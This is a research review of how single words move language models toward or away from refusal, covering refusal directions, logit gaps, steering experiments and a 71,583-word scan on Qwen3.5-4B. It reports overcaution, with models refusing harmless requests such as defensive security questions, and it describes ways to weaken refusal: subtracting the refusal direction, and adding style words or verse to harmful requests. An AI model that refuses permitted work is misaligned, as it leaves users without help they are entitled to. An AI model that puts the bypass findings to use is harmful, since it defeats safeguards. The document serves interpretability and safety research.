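Attention weights are a convenient measure because the model already computes them. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the last input token attends to nouns, verbs and other words. In Qwen2.5-7B, attention to verbs was similar for ordinary prompts, harmful prompts, and harmless prompts with alarming wording, even though verbs like "kill" seem the most likely to trigger refusal. Attention to nouns differed more, and was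 lowest for the harmless prompts with alarming wording. Such a difference between groups of prompts doesn't necessarily predict a word's effect. On the crossed grid for Qwen3.5-4B, none of the attention measures that Zhang and colleagues tried had an absolute rank correlation above 0.13 with the change in refusal, compared with 0.65 for the projection. Attention weights show how much one position draws on another, but not what information it takes or what later layers do with it.

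Pan and colleagues adapted relevance propagation to trace a projection further, back through the layers to the input tokens. The method divides up a completed calculation according to a fixed rule, so researchers still have to confirm a high score by changing the word.

Similarity scores depend heavily on the token position where the researcher measures them. The activation at each position can reflect only that token and earlier ones, so in "how do I kill a Python process", the activation at "kill" contains no information from "Python". On the crossed grid, scores measured at the word's own position had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the change in refusal. *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) found that a prompt's last token position separated harmful from harmless prompts most clearly.

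Measuring at the word's own position can give misleading scores. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes (simple classifiers on activations) for 55 kinds of harm on Llama-3.1-8B and used them to score individual words in 300 texts. The top ten words for employment scams at one layer included "say", "top" and "stopped", and "the" scored 0.94 for weapons at another. The activation at "the" also carries information from the words before it, so its high score may have little to do with the word itself.

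Other similarity scores compare the model's internal state at the start of the reply with a typical refusal state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use one to decide when to apply their remedy for overrefusal. These scores describe the whole prompt, so measuring one word's effect again requires changing that word.

### Reading the first token of the reply

The logit gap takes its reading from the model's output instead of a direction inside the network. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The logit gap compares the scores of tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", with those of tokens that usually begin an answer, such as "Sure". *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) defines it as

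$$G = \log \frac{\sum_{r \in R} \exp(z_r)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(z_c)}$$

where $R$ is the list of refusing openers, $C$ is the list of complying ones, and $z_r$ and $z_c$ are the logits of individual tokens on the two lists. This equals the logarithm of the total probability of the refusing openers divided by that of the complying ones.

Suppose that after the "kill" version of the Python question, refusing openers have a total probability of 0.60 and complying openers 0.30. The gap is log 2, or about 0.69. If the "stop" version gives 0.10 and 0.80, the gap is about −2.08. Changing "kill" to "stop" therefore lowers the gap by 2.77, which means the odds of a refusing opener relative to a complying one fall by a factor of 16.

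Measuring the logit gap takes little compute, since it needs one pass through the model and no sampled replies. It can also reveal small effects that sampling would miss. If one model refuses a prompt 99.9% of the time and another refuses it 99% of the time, both will usually refuse ten times out of ten, but their logit gaps will clearly differ.

How well the gap reflects behaviour depends on the lists. In the audio study, all 300 refusals by Qwen2.5-Omni that the researchers checked began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". A different model might start a helpful answer with "I can help", in which case "I" should not be on the refusing list. The gap also excludes every word outside the lists. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03 give the same gap, 0.69, as 0.60 and 0.30, although with the first pair the reply will almost certainly start with a word on neither list.

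*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports results for a simpler measure related to the gap, the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B begins its reply with "I can't". About 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 replies began this way. The log-probability predicted refusal only moderately well. When a prompt the model refused was compared with one it answered, the refused prompt had the higher log-probability 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

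A word might also change the gap by disturbing the output in general rather than by moving it towards refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) guards against this when it measures how much each part of a network contributes to refusal. It repeats the calculation with 16 pairs of randomly chosen token lists of the same size, then divides the result for the real lists by the median for the random ones. A ratio near 1 would mean that the effect is not specific to refusal. The same check would work for the effect of a word.

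Even a reliable logit gap measures only how the reply opens. The audio study treats it as a proxy and scores full replies separately, because control over the first token's logits didn't guarantee control over behaviour. A word can also change a refusal without preventing it. Joad and colleagues observed that removing the explicit harm terms from a request, while keeping its structure, changed the reason the model gave for refusing. If both replies begin with "I can't", the logit gap may hardly change, and the refusal count won't change.

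## How does a word reach the refusal decision inside the network?

The correlations in the previous section leave open how a word moves the model along the safety direction and whether that movement causes the refusal. Zhang and colleagues studied the first question by following the word through the layers of one model, Qwen3.5-4B. They tested causation in all eight models by changing the activations directly.

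### From the word to the generation boundary

The researchers compared the harm and neutral versions of each prompt in the crossed grid, at the word's position and at the generation boundary. At every layer, they split the difference into the same four parts as before (shared, prompt, word and interaction).

At the word's own position, the word part accounts for 70% to 88% of the difference. This would be expected if the position mainly encodes which word is there, since "bomb" differs from "garden" in other ways than "illegal" differs from "compass". The difference at this position also barely predicts refusal (the correlation is about 0.2, as mentioned earlier).

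At the generation boundary, the word part is larger than the shared part in the early layers, but the shared part is larger from layer 12 of 32 onward. So in the later layers, the state at the boundary depends more on what the harm words have in common than on which one the prompt contains. The projection at the boundary also correlates with refusal (0.65, from the previous section).

Words that cause large shifts don't start out further along the direction. The researchers ran each word through the model without a prompt, projected its activation onto the direction, and compared the result with the shift the word causes at the end of a real prompt. The rank correlation ranged from −0.35 to +0.04, depending on the layer. A word's embedding (the vector it starts with) contains enough information to predict its shift fairly well, but the network has to convert that information into movement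 along the direction.

### Which parts of the network write the shift

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, and a projection is a dot product, so the projection of the total is the sum of the projections of everything added. The template tokens at the boundary start from the same vectors in both versions of a prompt. The shift is therefore the sum of what each block adds for the harm word minus what it adds for the neutral twin:

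$$\Delta p = \sum_{l} \Big( \Delta p\big(a^{(l)}\big) + \Delta p\big(m^{(l)}\big) \Big)$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the output of the block in layer $l$ that moves information between positions, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP. Dividing each term by the total gives that block's share of the shift.

In Qwen3.5-4B, only 8 of the 32 layers use ordinary softmax attention, in which each position draws on a weighted mix of all earlier positions. The other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size running memory and updates it with each token. Up to the point where Zhang and colleagues read the direction, the MLPs contribute 73% of the shift, the DeltaNet layers 24% and the softmax-attention layers 3%. Nearly all of the shift comes from layer 18 onwards. Softmax attention directly to the word accounts for only 1% of the shift.

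An MLP works on one position at a time, so an attention or DeltaNet layer has to carry information from the word to the boundary. These shares measure which blocks write the final movement along the direction, and other blocks may have carried the information. A small share for attention therefore doesn't mean that it hardly matters.

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows how this calculation can miss a component that helps cause the shift. The direction in that example was (3, 4), with length 5. Suppose a harm word makes an attention layer add (4, −3) at the boundary, which is at right angles to the direction and so has a projection of zero. Suppose a later MLP responds to that change by adding (3, 4), whose projection is 5. The calculation attributes the whole shift to the MLP and none to the attention layer, even though the MLP was responding to the attention layer's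 change.

The 1% figure also covers only one route. Information about the word could reach the boundary through the DeltaNet layers, or in two steps through the template tokens in between. The softmax heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) do have access to the relevant information. A classifier trained on what they read from the word's position separated new harm words from neutral ones with 92% to 98% accuracy.

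### Does the model pay too much attention to harm words?

*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an earlier explanation of overrefusal. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, overrefusal comes from a shortcut in which the model attends to the harmful words in a prompt. On this account, the model refuses the programmer's question because it attends too much to "kill" and too little to "Python process".

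This account can conflate two parts of attention, the weights and the values. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every earlier position to determine how much weight that earlier position gets. It then adds up those positions' value vectors in proportion to their weights. A head could therefore give "bomb" and "garden" the same weight and still pass on very different information.

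This appears to be what happens in Qwen3.5-4B. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the token that ends the user's turn and summed the weights over all 128 softmax heads. Harm words received 7.17 and their neutral twins 7.36, or just under 6% of each head's attention on average. The difference was −0.19 (interval −0.61 to +0.28), so the data are compatible with no difference. With the query held fixed, the harm word's key scored slightly lower than its twin's.

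For this model and these appended words, then, extra attention to harm words doesn't explain the shift. This is some evidence against the attention account, but the account is about softmax attention, which unusually few of this model's layers use. A model with softmax attention in every layer might behave differently, although, as the previous section described, attention to verbs in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary softmax model, was similar for harmless and harmful prompts. The attention account was also meant to explain harmless requests with alarming words in their natural place, which differ somewhat from prompts with stray words added at the end.

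*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, from October 2026, gives attention a larger role but uses the term in a different sense. It compares whole harmful prompts with whole harmless ones in 18 chat models and their 18 base models, using one measure for recognising harm and another for writing refusal.

For recognition, the researchers trained a classifier on the output of each attention layer and each MLP, and tested how well it separated the two kinds of prompt. Averaged over layers, attention outputs did better in all 36 models, with the largest advantage in early layers. For refusal writing, they measured how much each output changes the logit gap (the model's leaning towards refusing openers over complying ones) and subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones:

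$$W = \overline{\Delta G}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{\Delta G}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Summed over layers, MLPs contributed more than attention in all 18 chat models. In the median model, about 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution came from the last quarter of the network.

The timing matters as well as the layer. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with step-by-step reasoning off, the median total just before the answer was 13.94 for MLPs and −1.47 for attention. With reasoning on, the MLP total stayed low throughout the reasoning, then jumped to 16.76 just before the visible answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the Qwen3.5 models only without reasoning, but this jump suggests that the boundary before the answer would still be important to examine when a model reasons first.

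The October study and the results on Qwen3.5-4B mostly measure different things, and their findings are compatible. The study shows that attention outputs contain information about harm, whereas Zhang and colleagues show that attention weights aren't higher on harm words and that softmax attention writes little of the shift itself. The two agree on the role of late MLPs, even though one measures probabilities of reply tokens and the other measures a direction fitted on single words.

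The October study also tested the pathway by intervention. The researchers paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones. They ran each harmless prompt with the outputs of some attention layers replaced with those from its harmful partner, at the position just before the reply. They repeated this while restoring the original outputs of selected later MLPs. If the attention layers affect refusal through those MLPs, restoring them should undo most of the effect. The table gives the number of harmless prompts refused, with reasoning off.

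| Model | Unmodified | Attention outputs copied | MLP outputs also restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

The results for the first three models fit the pathway. In a separate comparison on those models, restoring later attention outputs undid far less of the effect on the logit gap than restoring MLP outputs at the same layers, and in two models it made the effect larger. Which MLPs were restored mattered less, since a random set of later ones undid 30% to 84% of the effect, compared with 64% to 87% for the selected set.

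Qwen3.5-9B doesn't fit this pattern: copying attention outputs left its refusals unchanged, and restoring the MLPs undid only 11% to 19% of the small movement in the logit gap. Zhang and colleagues measured the MLP share in a model from the same series, so the two studies support each other less than they first appear to. If Qwen3.5-9B differs because it mixes layer types, the route from word to refusal may depend a good deal on a model's architecture.

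### Does the shift cause the refusal?

To test causation, Zhang and colleagues added a multiple of the shared shift $\mu$ to the residual stream at the two boundary positions. They did this once, while the model processed the prompt, and not while it wrote its reply. They measured doses relative to each model's own $\mu$, because the length of $\mu$ ranges from 0.90 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 42.6 in the largest. A dose of +1 adds the average effect of swapping a neutral word for a harm word, and a dose of −1 subtracts it.

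In all eight models, they used the same 136 prompts as for the correlations. They subtracted 1.5 times $\mu$ on prompts ending in a harm word to measure how much refusal fell, and added the same amount on the unmodified prompts to measure how much it rose. The table gives the results in percentage points. Its last two columns show how much more refusal the fitted direction removed than each of two kinds of random direction did.

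| Model | Removed | Created | Lead over random, equal length | Lead over random, equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28 | 39 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 34 | 27 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22 | 25 | 22 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25 | 28 | 26 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 11 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Reversing the sign of the dose reversed the effect, and halving the dose made the effect smaller. When the researchers resampled their data, this ordering held in at least 99% of resamples for every model. There is no obvious reason why an intervention that simply damaged the model would produce this pattern.

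The size of the push alone doesn't explain the change in refusal. Equally large pushes in the random directions, all at right angles to the fitted one, moved refusal by at most 2 points.

But equal length is a lenient standard. A network can be nearly insensitive to a push in most directions, because its later layers make little use of them. The fitted direction comes from differences between real prompts, so the model may respond to it more strongly in general, and refusal could change as a side effect. A fairer comparison uses a random push that disturbs the model's output by the same amount. The researchers measured this disturbance on harmless prompts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before the push, $p_0$, and after it, $p_a$:

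$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_a) = \sum_{v} p_0(v) \log \frac{p_0(v)}{p_a(v)}$$

The sum is over every token in the vocabulary. If a model had only two possible tokens, and a push changed their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.037. The divergence would be zero if the push didn't change the probabilities.

The random direction needed 1.7 to 4.7 times the dose to match the fitted direction's KL divergence. The fitted direction still removed more refusal in every model. In the two largest models, Qwen3.5-9B and 27B, it removed 22 and 25 points, while the random direction removed about 11 and 14. A good part of the effect in these two models may therefore come from disturbing the output in general. This estimate is rough because the researchers used only one KL-matched random direction per model.

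Neither control can rule out another meaningful direction, such as one for the unpleasantness that harm words tend to share.

The "removed" column may also not explain what the word did, because subtracting 1.5 times the average shift could counteract refusal that the word had caused through some other mechanism.

A second experiment on Qwen3.5-4B comes closer to removing only what the harm words add. The researchers subtracted $a\mu$ from the harm version of a prompt and added $a\mu$ to the neutral version. The difference between the two versions, which was $D_{pw}$, becomes

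$$\tilde{D}_{pw}(a) = (1-2a)\,\mu + (D_{pw} - \mu)$$

At $a$ = 0.5 the first term is zero, and the parts specific to the prompt, the word and their combination do not change. In the toy grid from the previous section, $\mu$ was 3, so the differences of 6, 2, 3 and 1 would become 3, −1, 0 and −2, which average zero.

On 288 combinations of new prompts and new words, this lowered refusal of the harm versions by 8.0 points and raised refusal of the neutral versions by 8.6. The average shift in refusal, counted as positive when it went the intended way, was 8.3 points, compared with −0.5 for a KL-matched random direction and 2.8 for the fitted direction with its signs scrambled, also KL-matched. Most of the effect came from the last token before the reply. Changing that token alone moved refusal by 7.0 points, while changing only the one before it moved refusal by 1.1.

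The replies also changed in substance, which the refusal label alone doesn't measure. The researchers separately labeled whether each reply provided what the user had asked for, and the share that did so rose by 7.2 points when they subtracted the direction and fell by 8.2 when they added it.

The experiments are good evidence that movement along the direction at the boundary raises refusal in all eight models, but weaker evidence that a harm word acts only in this way. Even the dose of −1.5, which is larger than the average shift, cancelled only 41% of the rise in refusal that the inserted word caused in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 92% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Phi-4-mini.

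### Is one direction enough?

A harm word might act through more than one direction, particularly if models have several kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026) compares eleven kinds in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They include refusals to produce hate speech, help with crime or give professional advice, as well as replies to incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. Another is the mistaken refusal of safe XSTest prompts.

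The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for harm and content policy formed one cluster, and those for missing information or missing abilities formed another.

They then added each direction in turn while the model answered 200 prompts. Half of the prompts called for a refusal and half didn't, and the unmodified model refused half of each group. Adding any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93% to 100% of those that didn't. The results for the other two models were mostly similar, although the direction for incomplete questions had almost no effect on Qwen-7B. The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The one for questions that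 treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

The researchers conclude that the eleven directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses. The figures above are weak evidence for this, because at these strengths the model refuses almost everything, and any two directions strong enough to cause that will look alike. The results at lower strengths are better evidence, because the directions still produced similar trade-offs between wanted and unwanted refusals. However, the directions from outside the safety categories took effect somewhat more gradually.

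Pushing along almost any refusal direction can cause refusal, but removing one often leaves the others able to cause it. In Gemma, no single direction ended more than 14.1% of the refusals in a pool drawn from the different categories when removed, but a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven ended 81.1%. In Llama-3-8B, the best single direction ended 39.1% and the mixed one 69.5%. The same paper also reports that removing the main safety direction suppressed most safety-related refusals, while the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. That is hard to reconcile with the small effects of removing the same direction on the mixed pool, where it ended 1.8% of the refusals in Gemma and 14.1% in Llama.

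The overlap may arise because the directions share components. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation down into a small number of active features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few. Two directions could therefore differ considerably and still each contain enough of the core features to cause refusal.

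The core also seems to extend beyond English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the refusal directions for different languages are roughly parallel.

One direction can therefore be useful for studying single words but still be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs on 24 harm words, so it probably captures harm-related refusals better than other refusals. A word such as "diagnose", which might prompt a model to refuse medical advice, could act partly through a direction they didn't measure.

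### Recognising harm and refusing it

There is another reason to doubt that a single direction tells the whole story, which is that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao and colleagues looked at requests where the two come apart, namely harmful instructions that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared each activation $h$ with the average for correctly refused harmful instructions and the average for correctly answered harmless ones:

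$$s(h) = \cos\big(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}\big)$$

A positive score means the activation is closer to the refused harmful group. At the last token of the user's text, harmful instructions tended to score positive even when the model had answered them, and harmless ones tended to score negative even when it had refused them. At the last template token, the score followed the model's behaviour instead, so harmful instructions it had answered tended to score negative and harmless ones it had refused tended to score positive. All three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters showed this reversal, though in Llama-2 it came only in later layers.

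This fits the results on Qwen3.5-4B rather well. In the crossed grid, the added word comes at the end of the user's text, which is where Zhao and colleagues found information about harm. The connection with refusal appears only at the template tokens that follow. The comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues contrast whole requests while the grid contrasts single words, and the models are different.

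Zhao and colleagues also used steering to test the separation between harmfulness and refusal. They took harmless instructions such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Without steering, the model should answer "No". Steering it along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", whereas steering it along the refusal direction still produced "No". If the refusal direction had represented a judgement of harm, steering along it should also have made the model say yes.

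In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that recognising harm and refusing are independent in the deeper layers. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found a recognition direction by switching off the attention heads most important for refusal, then training a classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They found an execution direction from what those heads add on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones.

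Adding the execution direction to ordinary harmless prompts from one dataset raised refusal from zero to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. This supports the idea that a model can refuse a harmless request, although the effect was much weaker in Mistral and Qwen. Suppressing the same direction made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The results for the recognition direction give less support for independence. The researchers added this direction while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, and counted how often a model interpreted the prompt in a harmful sense.

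| Model | Took the prompt in a harmful sense | Share of those replies that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% |

Making the model read a prompt as harmful nearly always caused refusal in Mistral and Qwen, but Llama mostly wrote something dark with a warning attached. Amplifying recognition of harm stopped causing refusal only when the refusal heads were off. This is better evidence that recognition normally acts through those heads than that recognition and refusal are independent. Because refusal depends on a set of attention heads, late MLPs are also unlikely to be the whole mechanism in models with ordinary attention.

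A harm word could therefore make refusal more likely either by making the model represent the request as more harmful or by acting mainly on the later step, which writes the refusal. Mistaken refusals seem to involve some of both. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* compared safe XSTest prompts that models refused with ones they answered, and the refused prompts had higher average scores for both recognition and refusal writing. Their recognition scores were still lower than those of plainly harmful requests, so these models refused some prompts they represented as only moderately harmful.

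## Do a few words move the direction far more than the rest?

In the experiments so far, researchers hand-picked harm words that they expected to matter. Those words do raise refusal, but testing only them can't show how unusual they are or which other words also raise it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the direction they had fitted on 24 harm words to score most of the everyday English vocabulary on Qwen3.5-4B.

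### Scoring 71,583 words

Of the 71,583 words, 43,544 are single tokens with at least three lowercase letters. Another 28,027 come from the 50,000 most frequent English words and take more than one token. The last 12 are harm words and neutral twins that were used in the earlier experiments but were in neither list.

The researchers appended each word to the end of 48 harmless prompts from OR-Bench Hard-1K that Qwen3.5-4B refuses. They recorded how far the word moved the projection at the generation boundary, without sampling a reply, for a total of about 3.4 million readings. This was practical because the model could process each prompt once and store the result, so each reading required computing only the added word and the template tokens after it.

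A word's score is its average shift over the 48 prompts:

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{p=1}^{48}\frac{\Delta_{pw}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Delta_{pw}$ is the change in projection when word $w$ follows prompt $p$, summed over the two boundary positions, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the projection across Hard-1K. A score of +1 means that the word typically moves a prompt by one standard deviation.

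The result for Qwen3.5-4B is a table of words ranked by score. Zhang and colleagues call the words at the top "feared" words and those at the bottom "courage" words, but the score measures only how far a word moves one number.

The ranking depends little on which of these prompts the researchers used. When they split the 48 prompts in half and ranked the words on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95. On average, the two top-100 lists shared 81 words.

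### How the shifts are spread

The table below gives the distribution. Its last column shows roughly where each value would fall if the shifts followed a bell curve, with each side scaled to match the 10th or 90th percentile.

| Position in the table | Shift | Bell curve with the same middle |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest word | −3.82 | −1.2 |
| 1st percentile | −1.16 | −0.7 |
| 10th percentile | −0.43 | −0.43 |
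| Median | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 90th percentile | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 99th percentile | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| 99.9th percentile | +0.77 | +0.5 |
| Highest word | +1.05 | +0.7 |

A small part of the vocabulary moves the direction much further than the rest, but it contains hundreds of words, not just a few. Four fifths of the words, about 57,000, have shifts between −0.43 and +0.15. The top 1%, about 716 words, have shifts of at least +0.47, and the top 0.1%, about 72 words, have shifts of at least +0.77. No sharp break separates these words from the others, and the upper tail is only moderately longer than a bell curve would produce.

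The lower tail is much longer. The lowest word is 3.73 below the median, while the highest is 1.14 above it. On these prompts, the words that move the model furthest move it away from refusal.

About 70% of the words have a negative shift, so adding a word to these prompts usually lowers the projection slightly. It therefore makes more sense to compare a word's shift with the median shift than with zero. One possible reason for the general drop is that the prompts already have high projections, and an irrelevant ending makes them look a little less like requests to refuse.

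### Harm words, neutral words and style words

The words at the top of the table are sexual terms, words for rape and the sexual abuse of children, slurs, and words for violent crime. The top ten words have shifts of +0.94 to +1.05. Only one of these ten was on the list of 99 harm words that the researchers had used in their insertion experiment.

The 99 words on that list score highly, with an average shift of +0.49. All of them are above the 84th percentile, and 52 are in the top 1%, where a random list of 99 words would have about one. But weapon and cyber words score lower than sexual terms and slurs. "Hack" is at the 99th percentile, "gun" at the 98th, "bomb" at the 97th and "shoot" at the 91st. The shift for "bomb" is less than half the shift for any of the ten highest words. This fits the earlier result that "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade" had the weakest effects on refusal among the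 24 harm words.

A list based on the usual categories of harmful request can therefore include words with large shifts, but it misses most of them. The 52 words from the list make up about 7% of the top 1%.

Most neutral words fall in a narrow range near the middle. Style words such as "poetic" are at the bottom, though they have no obvious connection to safety and the researchers weren't looking for them.

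It is less clear whether models also refuse requests about sex more than requests about weapons. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take images as well as text, found that child sexual exploitation and self-harm had the largest effects on refusal among twelve categories. Weapons, violent crime and sex-related crime had smaller effects. This order of topics partly matches the order of the words.

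Cui and colleagues, however, found that many models refused the sexual prompts in Hard-1K less often than its other prompts. Claude 3 Opus refused 39.2% of the sexual prompts, compared with 91.0% overall, and Llama-3-70B refused 18.9%, compared with 37.7%. Among three older Qwen models, the largest refused them slightly more often than average and the other two less often.

These results are compatible with the word table. The sexual prompts in Hard-1K are complete requests that are meant to be harmless, and a model may well classify them that way. In the scan, the sexual term appears at the end of a request about something else. The models also differ. But a high rank for a kind of word is poor evidence that the model tends to refuse requests about the corresponding topic.

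### What the words at the two ends do to refusal

A large shift matters here only if refusal changes with it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took ten words from the top and ten from the bottom of a second table, which they made by scanning words on 40 plain harmless prompts that the model almost never refuses. The second table ranks many words differently from the main one, but the ten highest words are above the 99.7th percentile in both.

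The researchers appended each of the ten top words to 20 harmless prompts. They had not used these prompts to choose the words, and the model refused them less than 1% of the time without an added word. It refused 37 percentage points more often with the top words than with their neutral twins (interval 28 to 47). The refusal rate ranged from 26% to 58% across the top words. It was at most 2% for nine of the twins and 9% for the other.

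That is a large effect for one word at the end of an ordinary request. But in 98.6% of the refusals, the reply treated the added word as part of the request, so the model seems to have refused the combination of the two.

The ten style words had the opposite effect. Compared with neutral twins, they lowered refusal by 30.0 points on 96 overrefused harmless prompts and by 18.6 points on 96 harmful ones. The model carried out the request in the style the word named. The main table ranked the ten words' effects well, with correlations of 0.89 on the harmless prompts and 0.65 on the harmful ones. But ten words are too few for a precise correlation, and half of the harmless prompts were among those used to build the table.

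*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence that style wording lowers refusal in other models. The researchers took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removed any wording about the style or format of the answer, leaving only the harmful subject. They gave both versions to 36 models. In 32 of the models, the requests succeeded more often with the style wording. The effect was largest for Mistral models, and small or reversed for Gemma and Llama.

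This is less controlled than a comparison with neutral twins. Removing the style wording often leaves a bare phrase that is no longer a request, so a model might give a less harmful answer simply because it has no instruction to follow. Xiao and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with their own style patterns, and the effect persisted. But most of those patterns concern format, such as a request for a list, whereas style words like "poetic" concern tone.

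Zhang and colleagues also cite Bisconti and colleagues (2025), who tested 25 frontier models and found that harmful requests succeeded up to 18 times as often in verse as in prose. Rewriting a whole request as a poem changes far more than one word, so this result supports the idea that style matters, but it is weaker evidence for the size of any single word's effect.

### Reassuring words that don't reassure

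Before they had the table, Zhang and colleagues tried to guess which words would lower refusal. They chose 24 words in six groups, including words suggesting that the request was educational, professional, fictional or authorised. None of the groups clearly lowered refusal. The fictional group had the largest fall, 2.9 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 9.1 points to a rise of 3.1. Words about containment raised refusal by 7.5 points.

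Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found something similar in real use. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authorisation or role and 11.6% of the others. The study counted vague answers that avoid the useful details as refusals.

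Students may have mentioned their authorisation more often when their requests sounded dangerous, which would produce this gap even if the mention had no effect. The researchers made a better comparison by removing the mentions of authorisation from the prompts, and refusal on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to get around their safety training. Models could also simply be treating such a claim as a sign that the request is sensitive.

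In the same study, a hand-made list of alarming words was of limited use for predicting refusals. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. But a classifier given only whether a prompt contained such terms or mentioned authorisation did barely better than guessing. It ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 57% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier that used an embedding of the whole prompt.

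These figures are weak evidence for Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that the models respond to meaning rather than to simple keywords, though the conclusion may be right. Judging from the refusal rates, only about 5% of the prompts contained a listed term, and those prompts account for roughly one refusal in eight. No classifier based on such a short list could have predicted most refusals. An embedding also contains information about every word in the prompt, including alarming ones that aren't on the list.

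### Does the ranking predict refusal on new prompts?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the table predicts refusal across its whole range, not only for the ten words at each end. For each of the eight models, they chose 40 words. They took 24 from eight percentile bins, three from each, ranging from the bottom 1% to the top 1%. The other 16 were words on which two tables differed, which makes the test harder.

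The researchers appended each word to prompts that the model refuses about half the time, so that a word could either raise or lower the refusal rate. Half of the prompts were harmless and half harmful. They used 64 prompts for Qwen3.5-4B and 32 for each of the other models, and sampled 20 replies per version. They had not used these prompts to build the tables, and they excluded the words used to fit the direction.

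On Qwen3.5-4B, refusal rose from each bin to the next. Words from the bottom 1% lowered it by 16.5 points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7 points. Each of the other seven models had its own table.

| Model | Top bin minus bottom bin (points) | Neighbouring bins in order, of 7 | Correlation, model's own table | Correlation, Qwen3.5-4B table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 71 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
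| Qwen3.5-2B | 39 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53 | 7 | 0.92 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50 | 7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 39 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Phi-4-mini | 57 | 7 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Each model's own table ranks the words' effects at least moderately well, and in some models very well. This is the best evidence that the table measures something relevant to refusal. Qwen3.5-0.8B has the highest correlation here, although its direction gave the lowest correlation in the earlier insertion experiment. This supports the earlier suggestion that the low correlation reflected how little the model's refusals had changed in that experiment.

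The correlations would probably be lower for 40 words picked at random, because most would come from the middle of the table, where the shifts differ very little. The researchers took as many words from the top 1% as from much larger bins, which gave extreme words far more weight than they have in the vocabulary. That is a sensible way to test whether large shifts go with large effects, but a correlation of 0.92 doesn't mean we can use the table to rank words with similar shifts, such as "garden" and "compass".

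### Do different models react to the same words?

The eight models partly agree on how they rank the words. The Qwen3.5-4B ranking correlates with those of the other seven models at 0.36 (Phi-4-mini) to 0.76 (Qwen3.5-9B). Correlations among those seven range from 0.29 to 0.81, and the Qwen3.5 models tend to agree most with each other.

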